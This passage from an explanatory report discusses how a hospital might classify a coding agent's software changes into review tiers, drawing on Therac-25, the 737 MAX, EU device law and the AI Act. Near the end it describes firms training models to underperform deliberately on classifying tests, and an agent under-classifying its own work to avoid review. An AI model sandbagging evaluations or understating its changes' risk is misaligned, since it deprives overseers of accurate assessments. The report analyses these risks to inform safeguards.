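A rota change that could leave intensive care one nurse short belongs in the high tier. But a ward manager might read the next day's rota every afternoon and be able to call in a replacement before the shift starts, when the gap could first cause harm. If tests show that managers reliably notice such gaps, the hospital could reasonably move the change to the middle tier. The manager inspects the rota itself, much as the FDA's inspector examines the materials, and keeps checking it after the tier falls, so lowering the tier doesn't remove the check that justified it.

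The pumps and the appointment form would get no such credit, because nobody can take back a wrong dose or a leaked record. paddo lists other changes that are hard to reverse, including sending emails, moving money and releasing mobile apps. A rota that texts staff their shifts would partly belong on that list, since a nurse may act on a wrong message before anyone corrects it.

Before giving credit for a human check, the hospital should look for competence, time, independence, the power to refuse and a measured detection rate. General programming skill seems to matter more for competence than familiarity with AI. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Bodkin and colleagues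 propose testing understanding directly by having an independent auditor choose a piece of work at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, they would stop developing it until they could. The proposal is for AI companies and has no track record yet, but a pump team could try a small version.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading catches more defects. The hospital should at least measure detection under the time limits its reviewers really face, because the rate from an unhurried test is weak evidence of how many defects they catch when rushed.

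An independent reviewer didn't direct the agent and doesn't rely on its account of the work. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, but the agent may repeat its original mistake. The author's status can also distort a review. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference, but engineers rated identical code higher when the label named a senior author. The hospital could hide the name of whoever submitted the agent's change.

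A reviewer also needs to be able to stop a change, and *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) suggests that reviewers of agents' work often can. In five software projects, someone other than the author approved 35% of agent changes and 53% of human ones. Only 12% of the unapproved agent changes were merged, compared with 61% of the unapproved human ones, mostly because human authors merged their own work. The approval also has to cover the final version. GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes afterwards, but *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that this works only where a team has protection in place. An approval record can't justify a lower tier if it falsely claims that a person did the review.

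Teams seem most likely to skip the detection rate condition, because comments and approvals are easier to count. Some of the Microsoft engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, so Butler and colleagues made at least one comment compulsory partway through. But a reviewer can leave a comment without finding the bug. The hospital could count how many planted faults its reviewers catch, but it would need to plant a fair number. If reviewers caught 12 of 20, the measured rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Even ward managers who noticed 59 planted rota gaps in a row might still be missing one in 20.

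A measured rate would also help the hospital decide whether it needs a check at all:

faulty changes = faulty changes caught ÷ detection rate

If reviewers catch six faulty rota changes in 500 and their detection rate is 60%, about ten of the 500 were faulty and four went live. Without reviewers, all ten would have gone live. If those ten faults would only have double-booked porters, the hospital might decide to stop reviewing that kind of change and fix the mistakes afterwards. It would need to measure the detection rate again whenever the reviewers or the agent's model changed, since a new model may make mistakes unlike the old planted faults.

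## How do hazards come to be misclassified by mistake?

Many misclassifications are honest mistakes, though some people choose a low class on purpose. Often the assessment relied on assumptions about a safeguard, a human response or the design that no longer held. The Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX are well-documented cases, and a team with a coding agent could repeat both mistakes much faster because its software changes every day. People also interpret the same rules differently. A second, independent classification can catch some of these errors. Moving a doubtful change up a tier is often worth the extra review, but only while reviewers have time to spare.

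### A safeguard disappears but the assessment stays

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger, with a filter in its path to spread and weaken it. A turntable moved the filter into place. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

Leveson and Turner explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer, AECL, did not duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

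AECL analysed the new machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis apparently left out software faults. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained. It assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to the computer selecting the wrong energy, but that figure seems to cover only hardware failures in the computer, and AECL gave no justification for it.

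The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks prevented any injuries. Nobody recognised the error in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence that the whole machine was safe, but only weak evidence that its software was.

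IEC 62304 guards against AECL's mistake by requiring manufacturers to assume that the software will fail. Without the interlocks, a software fault could lead directly to a lethal dose, so the software would be class C.

AECL's later analysis was more cautious. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, AECL did not count on the software to limit the effects of its own faults. A consultant hired to inspect the code found no faulty paths in the functions that controlled beam scanning and energy selection, but could not be confident in code that complex. AECL added independent hardware interlocks for both functions. The analysis was still weak in assigning every kind of software fault the same failure rate, one in 10,000 per hour. Leveson and Turner compare this to using one rate for everything that can go wrong with a car.

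The hospital could lose a safeguard without any change to its rota software. Suppose it moves certain rota changes from the high tier to the middle tier because ward managers read the next day's rota every afternoon. A year later, managers get a phone app that shows only their own shifts, and they stop checking the full rota. Nobody thinks to reconsider the tier because the rota software hasn't changed.

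A coding agent can also reuse code without the safeguard that made it safe. On the website, a routine that guesses whether 03/04 means March or April may be harmless because visitors confirm the date on the next screen. If the agent reuses the routine to schedule infusions without that confirmation step, a wrong guess could go unnoticed.

To prevent this, the hospital could list the safeguards that each tier depends on and test them regularly. Leveson and Turner similarly recommend recording the reasons for design decisions, so that later changes don't accidentally undo them. The hospital should also check that any backup safeguard is independent. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that companies still use.

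### People don't respond as expected

MCAS was an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. False sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report from the US accident investigator, Boeing had rated this hazard as "major" in normal flight conditions. Seattle Times journalists Gates, Miletich and colleagues reported the rating as "hazardous", one level higher. They may have been describing a rating for other flight conditions, but "major" is the official category for the hazard seen in the crashes.

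The difference between a major and a hazardous failure depends largely on the pilots. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, defines a major failure as one that significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload. A hazardous failure causes so much workload or physical distress that the crew cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely. A catastrophic failure prevents continued safe flight and landing.

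Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, counter it immediately and follow a memorised procedure. The NTSB notes that these assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that reproduced the tail movement MCAS would cause.

But Boeing didn't simulate the sensor fault that caused the movement. On the real flights, that fault also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The pilots had to work out what was wrong during these warnings. On the first flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew didn't fully counter the last few.

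A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. They switched off the electric controls for the tail and adjusted it by hand. KNKT adds that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had warned them that the aircraft was diving. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing expected, but they couldn't be relied on to do so promptly.

The low rating also made the mistake harder to discover. AirInsight, an aviation website, quotes a finding by the Indonesian investigators that a "major" rating didn't require Boeing to carry out two more rigorous failure analyses. Only hazardous and catastrophic failures required them. Any tiered scheme has this problem, because a change placed in too low a tier misses the review most likely to reveal the error. The hospital should therefore have someone read a random sample of its low-tier changes.

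The hospital could make a similar assumption about its on-call engineer. Suppose it puts a change to the rota in the middle tier because the engineer can restore the old version within ten minutes. In a drill with one alarm, the engineer does this in six minutes. But if the fault is in the shared date-handling library, the pumps and the website will raise alarms too, and the engineer will rightly go to the pumps first, so the rota could stay wrong for hours. A realistic drill would introduce the fault in the library so that all the alarms go off.

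### The system outgrows its class

During development, Boeing expanded MCAS to work at low speeds too, and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. According to the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that the new limit was much higher than the original safety assessment had specified.

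The NTSB reports that after a revision in March 2016, Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same. The NTSB describes tests up to MCAS's maximum authority, but according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing hadn't tested the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. The accounts may differ because the maximum in those tests was the older, lower one. In any case, a reassessment that keeps the old assumptions about pilots can easily produce the same rating.

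A coding agent's task can grow during a session. For example, someone asks the agent to correct a closing time on the visiting-hours page, and the agent traces the error to the date library and edits that instead. The change then belongs in the high tier, even though the request belonged in the low one. A team should therefore classify each change twice, once from the request and once from the files and data the agent altered, and keep the stricter result.

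A script's growth over many sessions is harder to notice. Suppose the agent writes a script that lists shifts with too few nurses. A month later, the script also emails the ward managers, and later it moves nurses between wards by itself. Each change adds only a few lines, but the script now determines how many nurses intensive care has. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one may never notice how much more the script does than it did at first.

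Kang would raise a task's tier when its scope expands, but someone has to notice the expansion first. Written limits would help. The original assessment could state that the script only reads the rota and sends no messages, and an automated check could block any version that does more. Leveson and Turner describe a similar rule for US Air Force contractors that build space systems. If a design or operating limit changes after approval, the contractor has to update its risk report with every change that affects safety.

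### The dangerous connection isn't on record

A team can also misjudge a change because it doesn't know what depends on the code being changed. The Therac-25 used some Therac-20 routines, but AECL's quality assurance manager told a customer that the two programs had been developed independently from a common base. The manager apparently didn't know about the shared routines until someone found a bug in the Therac-20 that was related to one of the Therac-25 accidents.

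Current tools can list which programs call a routine, but they may miss programs that share only data. Suppose the rota software maintains a staff table that the hospital's pumps check before letting a nurse override a dose limit in an emergency. If the agent changes how the rota software stores night staff, night nurses may be unable to override the limit, even though the pumps and the rota software share no code.

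The hospital could find some of these links by logging which programs read each table. A month of logs might still miss this one if no nurse needed the override in that time. Asking the pump engineers what happens in rare emergencies would probably help more than another month of logging.

Registers of critical code also go out of date. Kang lists this as one of four threats to GAIE and recommends reviewing the register every quarter. At forty changes a day, the hospital's agent would make about 3,600 changes between reviews. Updating the register with each change would be safer. For example, an automated check could block any new program that supplies data to the pumps until someone has added it to the register.

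### People read the same rules differently

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) studied how 78 employees of one large global company classified AI systems under the EU AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, from low to unacceptable. The researchers turned the Act's rules into an online questionnaire with definitions, examples and links to the law. Eleven participants used it on real projects while researchers watched, and the other 67 used it alone.

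Of the 67, 21 (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws applied to their system and required an outside assessment. In the observed sessions, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system when the question was about its intended purpose, and this often led to the wrong class. The FDA does want manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse when they choose a documentation level, so someone who knows that scheme well may make this mistake when using another.

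Participants valued access to an expert, but only six of the 67 opened the expert's contact details. They used definitions and examples much more. The hospital could therefore give its staff a page of example changes, each with its tier and the reason for it, rather than rely on them to ask when unsure.

Schnitzer and colleagues saw participants misclassify systems but didn't report an error rate. They also didn't have several people classify the same system, so their results can't show how often assessors disagree.

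Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, did measure errors, but those of AI models. They took 42,000 descriptions from China's register of medical devices and tested whether models could predict the official risk class, from I (low) to III (high). XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, matched the official class 86% of the time. Its errors went in both directions:

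| Official class | Share XGBoost got right | Share it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | 26% | 74%, all rated too high |
| II (medium risk) | 85% | 15%, rated too high or too low |
| III (high risk) | 87% | 13%, all rated too low |

The overall accuracy doesn't show the most dangerous error, which is rating about one in eight high-risk devices too low. Han and colleagues report a higher overall accuracy of 88% for another model, a neural network, but this conflicts with their results by class. Overall accuracy can't be higher than the best result for a single class, which was 83% for that model.

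Two small language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, scored only about 46%. Because the models are so small, their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models could do. Han and colleagues also give the sample size for that test inconsistently, as 1,000 devices in some places and ten in another.

A device description is also very different from a code change. But if an automated classifier underrated the hospital's pump changes as often as XGBoost underrated high-risk devices, about one pump change every two days would go into too low a tier. The hospital could avoid most of those errors by always putting changes to the pump software in the high tier and using the classifier only to find other changes that belong in that tier.

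### Two classifications are better than one

The hospital could have two people classify the same changes without seeing each other's answers. The percentage of changes on which they agree can be misleading, because most changes are harmless and the two will often agree by chance.

Suppose each assessor puts 20 of 200 changes in the high tier, and they agree on 180 of the 200. This 90% agreement sounds good. But if each had picked 20 changes at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%:

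0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%

A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the assessors achieved:

kappa = (90% − 82%) ÷ (100% − 82%) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The assessors agreed on ten high-tier changes, and each picked ten that the other didn't. If the hospital uses the stricter rating for each change, 30 changes go in the high tier instead of the 20 that each assessor chose.

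The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many dangerous changes both assessors missed. If all 30 really belong in the high tier and the assessors' oversights are independent, the total number of high-tier changes is about:

20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40

Both would therefore have missed about ten. The true number could be higher, because people who use the same outdated register tend to miss the same things. A pump engineer and a ward nurse would be a good pair, since the engineer knows the code and the nurse knows what happens when it fails.

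Disagreements are also useful for improving the rules. If the assessors keep disagreeing about changes to the appointment form, the definition of a privacy harm is probably unclear, and the hospital should rewrite it before settling individual cases.

### A trial before the tiers take effect

During the trial period that Kang recommends, the hospital would record tiers without enforcing them, so a wrong one would do no harm.

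The trial should be long enough to test the low tier properly. As with clean deployments, even if an expert checked 299 low-tier changes and found none underrated, the true rate could still be 1%. At 18 low-tier changes a day, that would be one underrated change every five or six days. The trial would also reveal little about rare events, such as a pump emergency that happens once a year.

After the trial, Kang would introduce the tiers first for internal tools, then for code that affects customers, and finally for the most critical functions. This makes sense for a company whose agents begin with harmless work. The hospital's agent already changes pump software, so it would be safer to start with the highest tier. Enforcement mistakes there mostly waste time, but in the low tier they let changes through unread.

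### Learning from incidents

After an incident, a team should check the classification as well as repair the fault. When a patient was overdosed in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a fault in the switch that reported the turntable's position. It couldn't reproduce the fault, but redesigned the mechanism and claimed the new one was at least 100,000 times better. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause.

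The FDA classified the resulting recall as Class II, which covers temporary or reversible harm and cases where serious harm is unlikely. The patient died of cancer that November but, had they lived, would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose. The following February, AECL told another hospital that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. The two overdoses in Tyler happened over the next two months.

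If the hospital can't reproduce a fault, it should keep the affected software in the high tier until it can explain what happened. It should also check everything else that received a lower tier for the same reason, because if one manager has stopped reading the rota, others may have too.

Reassessment also depends on people reporting what they saw. After the 737 MAX landed safely on its previous flight, the captain reported the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but KNKT found that the report left out the shaking control column and the unwanted tail movement. A report of "fixed by restarting" can hide a serious hazard in the same way. The hospital should ask on its incident form what people had to do to recover, even when nobody was hurt.

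### When to move a doubtful change up a tier

Putting a dangerous change in too low a tier usually costs far more than putting a harmless one in too high a tier. Suppose a high-tier review costs $200, including the delay, and would prevent a loss of $500,000. The review pays for itself once the chance of that loss exceeds:

$200 ÷ $500,000 = 0.04%

This is one in 2,500. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch fewer, the chance of loss has to be higher before the review is worthwhile:

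| Share of faults caught | Chance of loss at which the review pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| 60% | 0.067%, or 1 in 1,500 |
| 39% | 0.10%, or about 1 in 1,000 |

A team can also work out how much doubt justifies a higher tier. Suppose 2% of the changes that belong in the high tier would cause such a loss without a review, and reviewers catch 60% of those. Reviewing a change that certainly belongs there then saves $6,000 on average:

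2% × 60% × $500,000 = $6,000

For a doubtful change, a $200 review is worthwhile if the chance that the change belongs in the high tier is more than about 3.3% ($200 ÷ $6,000). An assessor who is 95% sure that a change is harmless can therefore still be right to move it up.

But this rule can fail if the team applies it to too many changes. Suppose the hospital's reviewers have twelve hours a day. They spend two hours on the rota and ten on the ten high-tier changes, of which four are to the pumps and six are to the appointment form. An assessor then decides that each of the other 18 website changes has a 5% chance of belonging in the high tier, and moves them all up. Reviewers now have the same ten hours for 28 changes. Suppose the rush halves the share of faults they catch.

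| | Before | After moving up 18 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each high-tier change | 60 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Share of faults caught | 60% | 30% |
| Average daily saving on the original ten changes | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Average daily saving on the 18 added changes | None | $2,700 |

Each upgrade looked worthwhile by itself, but together they made the hospital about $27,000 a day worse off. The dollar amounts are invented and probably far too high for a real hospital. A smaller loss or a lower fault rate would shrink all the savings by the same proportion, so the comparison would still hold. But it depends on how much worse reviewers get when they hurry, which the hospital would have to measure.

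Hiring more reviewers would be better in this example. Giving the 18 changes a full hour each would cost $3,600 a day and save $5,400. If the hospital can't hire anyone, it should move up only the changes it has most reason to doubt.

Too many false alarms can also change how people respond to real ones. A radiation therapist at one clinic reported that the Therac-25 had an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified to having become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which did not involve patient safety. In Hamilton, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose", and the operator followed standard practice by pressing the key to proceed four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single dose.

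The hospital should therefore track how often reviewers find that an upgraded change belonged in the high tier. If they find none among several hundred upgraded changes of one kind, the hospital should stop upgrading that kind and have reviewers spend the time on the pumps again.

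## How do developers obtain a lower class than the hazard warrants, and what prevents it?

Developers can obtain a lower class than the hazard warrants by describing a product narrowly, dividing it into parts or taking credit for a safeguard that barely works. This is class-shopping, which is different from getting a lower class by making the product safer. Rules make class-shopping harder when they base the class on what the software does, not only on what its maker says about it. A hospital with a coding agent could also have an independent reviewer classify the changes, group related ones and audit a random sample. Auditing 5% of changes would find at least one of 20 under-classified changes about 64% of the time.

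### Safer products and safer descriptions

A manufacturer that wants a lower class may be responding as the rules intend. It might add a narrow tube to an infusion pump to limit the flow, or move the help menu to separate hardware so that the menu can't disturb dosing. Both changes cost money, and less paperwork is one reason to make them.

To recognise class-shopping, ask whether the same fault could still do the same harm. If it could, only the description has changed.

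| Response | Could the same fault still do the same harm? | Should the class fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a mechanical limiter to the pump | No | Yes |
| Run the help menu on its own hardware | No, a fault in the menu can't reach the dosing function | Yes, for the menu |
| Remove a feature that suggests doses | No | Yes |
| Call the suggested doses "general information" | Yes | No |
| Document the menu and the dosing function separately, but let them share memory | Yes | No |
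| Add a nurse's signature without giving the nurse time to check | Yes | No |

Some responses are harder to judge, such as a manufacturer's statement that its pump is not for newborns. The statement makes patients safer where hospitals follow it, but not where staff use the pump on newborns anyway, so the manufacturer would need to know how people use the pump.

### How medical products end up in a lower class

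*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) examines how design choices affect the legal status of a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke. Researchers in human–computer interaction worked through ten design questions, such as whether the chatbot volunteers advice, and four legal scholars reviewed the answers over three rounds. The results are interpretations of EU law, which regulators may read differently.

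How a product is regulated depends heavily on its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer declares. A wooden stick is a food accessory when it holds a popsicle, but an identical stick is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for holding down a patient's tongue. A chatbot in an app store that recommends a daily walk for general wellbeing would usually fall outside device law. If a hospital gives stroke patients that chatbot at discharge to help them recover movement, the same advice may count as treatment. This makes some sense, because patients are more likely to rely on advice from their hospital, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to keep the declared purpose vague.

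A successful wellness claim takes a product out of the device classes. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots, none of which had approval as a medical device in the EU, the US or Australia as of September 2024. Yet 59% were presented as medical experts, for example with "Doctor" or "Nurse" in the name. The name doesn't determine whether a chatbot is a medical device, because one called a doctor may only explain general facts, while one with a modest name may advise on treatment.

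A small difference in a chatbot's answer can determine whether it is legally a medical device. Suppose a patient asks whether to take a blood thinner in the morning. A chatbot that displays the time in the medical record is only retrieving information. One that tells the patient they are wrong and should take it at noon is correcting their treatment, which may make it a medical device, even though the patient will probably do the same thing after either answer.

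In *When is Software a Medical Device?*, Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022) argue that manufacturers can most easily keep software out of the device rules through the intention they state for it. They propose that regulators also look at what the software can do, what data it collects and how it analyses them. The software would count as a medical device if either the manufacturer's statements or the software's behaviour showed a medical purpose. This isn't the law, but Marsfeldt and colleagues think regulators may reassess a chatbot whose replies repeatedly go beyond its stated purpose.

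Splitting a product can be good engineering or a way to obtain a lower class. In EU device law, the riskiest function sets the class of an integrated system. If a chatbot's health answers belong in class I and its behavioural prompts in class IIb, the whole chatbot is in class IIb. A manufacturer can avoid this by putting the medical function in a separate module, which a general wellness chatbot calls only when necessary. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, regulators may still assess the whole system if its parts are tightly integrated or the manufacturer markets them as one clinical product. An engineer would also ask whether a fault in the wellness part could change what the medical module does.

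Human review does less to lower software's class than a manufacturer might hope. Under the current EU rules, software that supports decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, however carefully a person reviews its output. Meaningful review may do no more than keep it out of a higher class. Showing clinicians the raw data can have more effect. Marsfeldt and colleagues think that a tool that adds up questionnaire scores probably stays in class I if clinicians can check the totals against the patient's answers, but probably rises to class IIa if they can't.

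Classes can even discourage safeguards. Some recovery questionnaires ask about suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that collects the answers only for research statistics is outside device law, but it probably becomes a class IIb device if it automatically alerts a clinician. A manufacturer that wants a low class therefore has a reason to omit the alert, although it may be the most protective option. The manufacturer could keep the low class by showing a standard message with a helpline number or by leaving out the question, but leaving it out might be negligent for stroke patients, who have an elevated risk of suicide. Marsfeldt and colleagues note that alerts could make some patients less willing to answer honestly. The hospital's tiers could also discourage safeguards, since a developer could avoid waiting for a high-tier review by leaving an alarm out of a pump.

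A company can also start in class I and add riskier functions later. In class I it can usually release improvements after updating its own documents, whereas a substantial change to a class IIa product typically requires another outside review and more clinical evidence. Marsfeldt and colleagues suggest this path to learn from patients and clinicians early. It becomes class-shopping if the company stays in class I after adding the riskier functions.

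### Europe's Rule 11

Rule 11, the EU's classification rule for medical software, shows how hard it is to set the boundary of a low class. It determines the device risk class, not the software safety class in IEC 62304.

Under the directive that applied until 2021, many programs were in class I, the lowest device risk class, and their manufacturers declared their own compliance with the requirements. The old rules often allowed this, so it wasn't necessarily class-shopping. But class I could include software with serious uses. Ludvigsen and colleagues mention a Google program for diagnosing disease that was in class I when they wrote.

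The 2017 regulation that replaced the directive introduced Rule 11. Under this rule, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, IIb or III, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that monitors processes in the body is in class IIa or IIb. Other medical software, such as a simple fertility calculator, is in class I. From class IIa upwards, a manufacturer needs a review by a notified body, usually a private company with official authority to assess devices.

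Most medical software informs some decision, so little of it stayed in class I. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says virtually none did, and Osborne Clarke, another law firm, says many products ended up in a higher class than expected. The Johner Institute warns that the rule could further weaken innovation in Europe. These firms advise manufacturers, but an official evaluation also found unnecessary costs and delays in the device rules as a whole, according to *Medical devices*, a European Parliament briefing (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026).

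Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that medical AI in class IIa or above under device law automatically counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A company that keeps its product in class I can therefore often avoid both the stricter device requirements and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would rewrite the rule. Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said the aim is for the class to follow clinical risk more closely and not to rise where software has little effect on patients (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

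The proposed text makes class I the starting point. It then lists exceptions based on how serious the patient's situation is and whether the software's output "drives" care, by guiding the next step, or only "informs" it. The Commission wants to follow an international risk scale that also has a category for software that diagnoses or treats directly. Combining the proposed text with that scale gives these classes:

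| Patient's situation | Output diagnoses or treats | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I or IIa | I or IIa |

The bottom row is uncertain because the proposal puts software for a disease "in a non-serious situation" in class IIa without specifying what the output is used for. Taken literally, this leaves almost nothing in class I, since every situation is critical, serious or non-serious. If the phrase covers only software that diagnoses or treats directly, as the international scale suggests, software that drives or informs care for minor conditions would be in class I.

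Commentators disagree about the result. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would remain in at least class IIa, which fits the literal reading. deGRANDSON, a training company, expects the vast majority to drop to class I. That seems too optimistic even on the more generous reading, because software that only informs care in a serious situation would still be in class IIa. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* expects software to move to a lower class but doesn't estimate how much. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, complains that class I is the default on paper but has almost no practical use because the exceptions are broad.

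The literal reading fits the wording better than the generous one, which is closer to the Commission's stated aim. Alkhayat conceded that the Commission had found it hard to turn a risk table into legal text, and asked for suggestions.

The new terms would also give manufacturers more ways to shop for a lower class. Suppose an app suggests remedies for hay fever. Its maker could declare that it only informs care in a non-serious situation, even though someone having an asthma attack might open it. COCIR, a trade association for medical technology companies, considers "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" too open to interpretation and has proposed different wording.

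As of early December 2026, the 2017 version still applied. The European Parliament's health committee had approved most of the proposed revision, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that the member states' separate position would mean fewer independent checks, though the association represents German inspection companies, whose business includes such checks. The UK government, which follows the reform because EU device rules apply in Northern Ireland, expects adoption in the second quarter of 2027, and Rule 11 could still change before then.

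The proposal would also let a notified body agree in advance to certain planned changes, which the manufacturer could then make without asking each time. This idea is less disputed, and it could reduce class-shopping by making the correct class less burdensome, so that a company gains less from a lower one. The hospital could do something similar for simple pump edits, such as renaming a variable, much as Meta approves a mechanical edit once.

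### Avoidance under the AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, list ways in which firms might follow the wording of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. They use the term "avoision" for such conduct, which lies between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. A firm might try to stay outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption or get into a less regulated category. Their examples include:

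- **A human veneer.** The firm has a person pass on the system's advice, then argues that the system isn't autonomous enough to count as AI. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the danger may be no smaller.
- **Research in name.** The firm treats commercial development as scientific research, which the Act exempts.
- **A general product.** The firm sells a general-purpose model that schools happen to use, not a system for education, which could be high-risk.
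- **Deliberate underperformance.** The firm trains a model to do badly on the tests that would put it in a stricter category. Volkswagen did something comparable with cars whose emissions fell during testing.

Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Firms therefore have good reason to obey the letter of the law while reducing what it requires of them. But because the Act was new, Yew and colleagues mostly predicted these strategies and had little evidence that firms used them. Their precedents come largely from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for instance, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that weren't legally "genetically modified".

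The Act also lets providers decide for themselves whether some systems are high-risk, which Yew and colleagues call a self-grading loophole. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but under Article 6 of the version adopted in 2024, a provider can decide that its system is an exception, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people can't be an exception. The provider has to document its reasons before selling the system, register the system and show the assessment to the authorities on request. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the requirements, it can impose a fine.

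Providers need to check the latest wording because the EU has been amending the Act through the AI Omnibus package. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty for these systems, and Gleiss Lutz noted in May 2026 that the package had not yet been formally adopted. The duty to write down the reasons is valuable either way, because it commits the provider to an explanation before anyone knows whether the system will cause harm.

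Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that risk classes change the behaviour they are supposed to describe. Firms design systems around the categories, and may split up or rebrand a high-risk system without making it much safer. Paz doesn't think finer categories would help, because firms would adapt to those too. The paper instead recommends simulating rules in advance and revising them as people respond.

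Paz offers no data on how common this is, and the argument goes too far if it implies that classes are useless, because a flow limiter protects patients even if the manufacturer added it only to get a lower class. The hospital could test Paz's prediction by comparing its changes before and after it introduces tiers. If many more changes fall just below a threshold afterward, people are probably writing them to stay below it.

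### Class-shopping with a coding agent

A developer at the hospital facing a deadline has a reason to avoid the high tier, where each change waits for an hour of review. The methods used to get medical products a lower class than their hazard warrants would also work here, and an agent makes them quicker.

A developer could get a lower tier by describing a task narrowly. Suppose ward managers use a screen to confirm that they have read the next day's rota, and a developer asks the agent to "shorten the text on the rota's confirmation screen". This sounds like a low-tier change, but if the shorter version drops the list of unfilled shifts, it removes the safeguard that kept other rota changes in the middle tier.

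Developers can obtain a lower tier by dividing a change wherever the tier depends on size. In the hospital's invented severity table, a possible loss of up to $25,000 is low and one of up to $250,000 is middle. A correction to supplier payments that could misdirect $200,000 is therefore in the middle tier. If the developer asks the agent for eight batches of $25,000 each, every batch qualifies for the low tier. All eight would probably contain the same fault, so the hospital could still lose $200,000.

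A developer could also claim a review that exists in name only. For example, the developer might list a ward manager's daily check on the form when the manager has only agreed to receive the rota by email.

An agent that classifies its own work has a conflict of interest, even if nobody intends to deceive. It is instructed to finish tasks, and a high tier makes it stop and wait. Staff may add to the pressure by rewriting its instructions whenever too many tasks get stuck in review, until the agent rarely chooses the high tier. The agent's classification is also likely to repeat any misunderstanding in its code. If it wrongly believes that the pumps don't use the date library, it will write an unsafe change and classify it as harmless.

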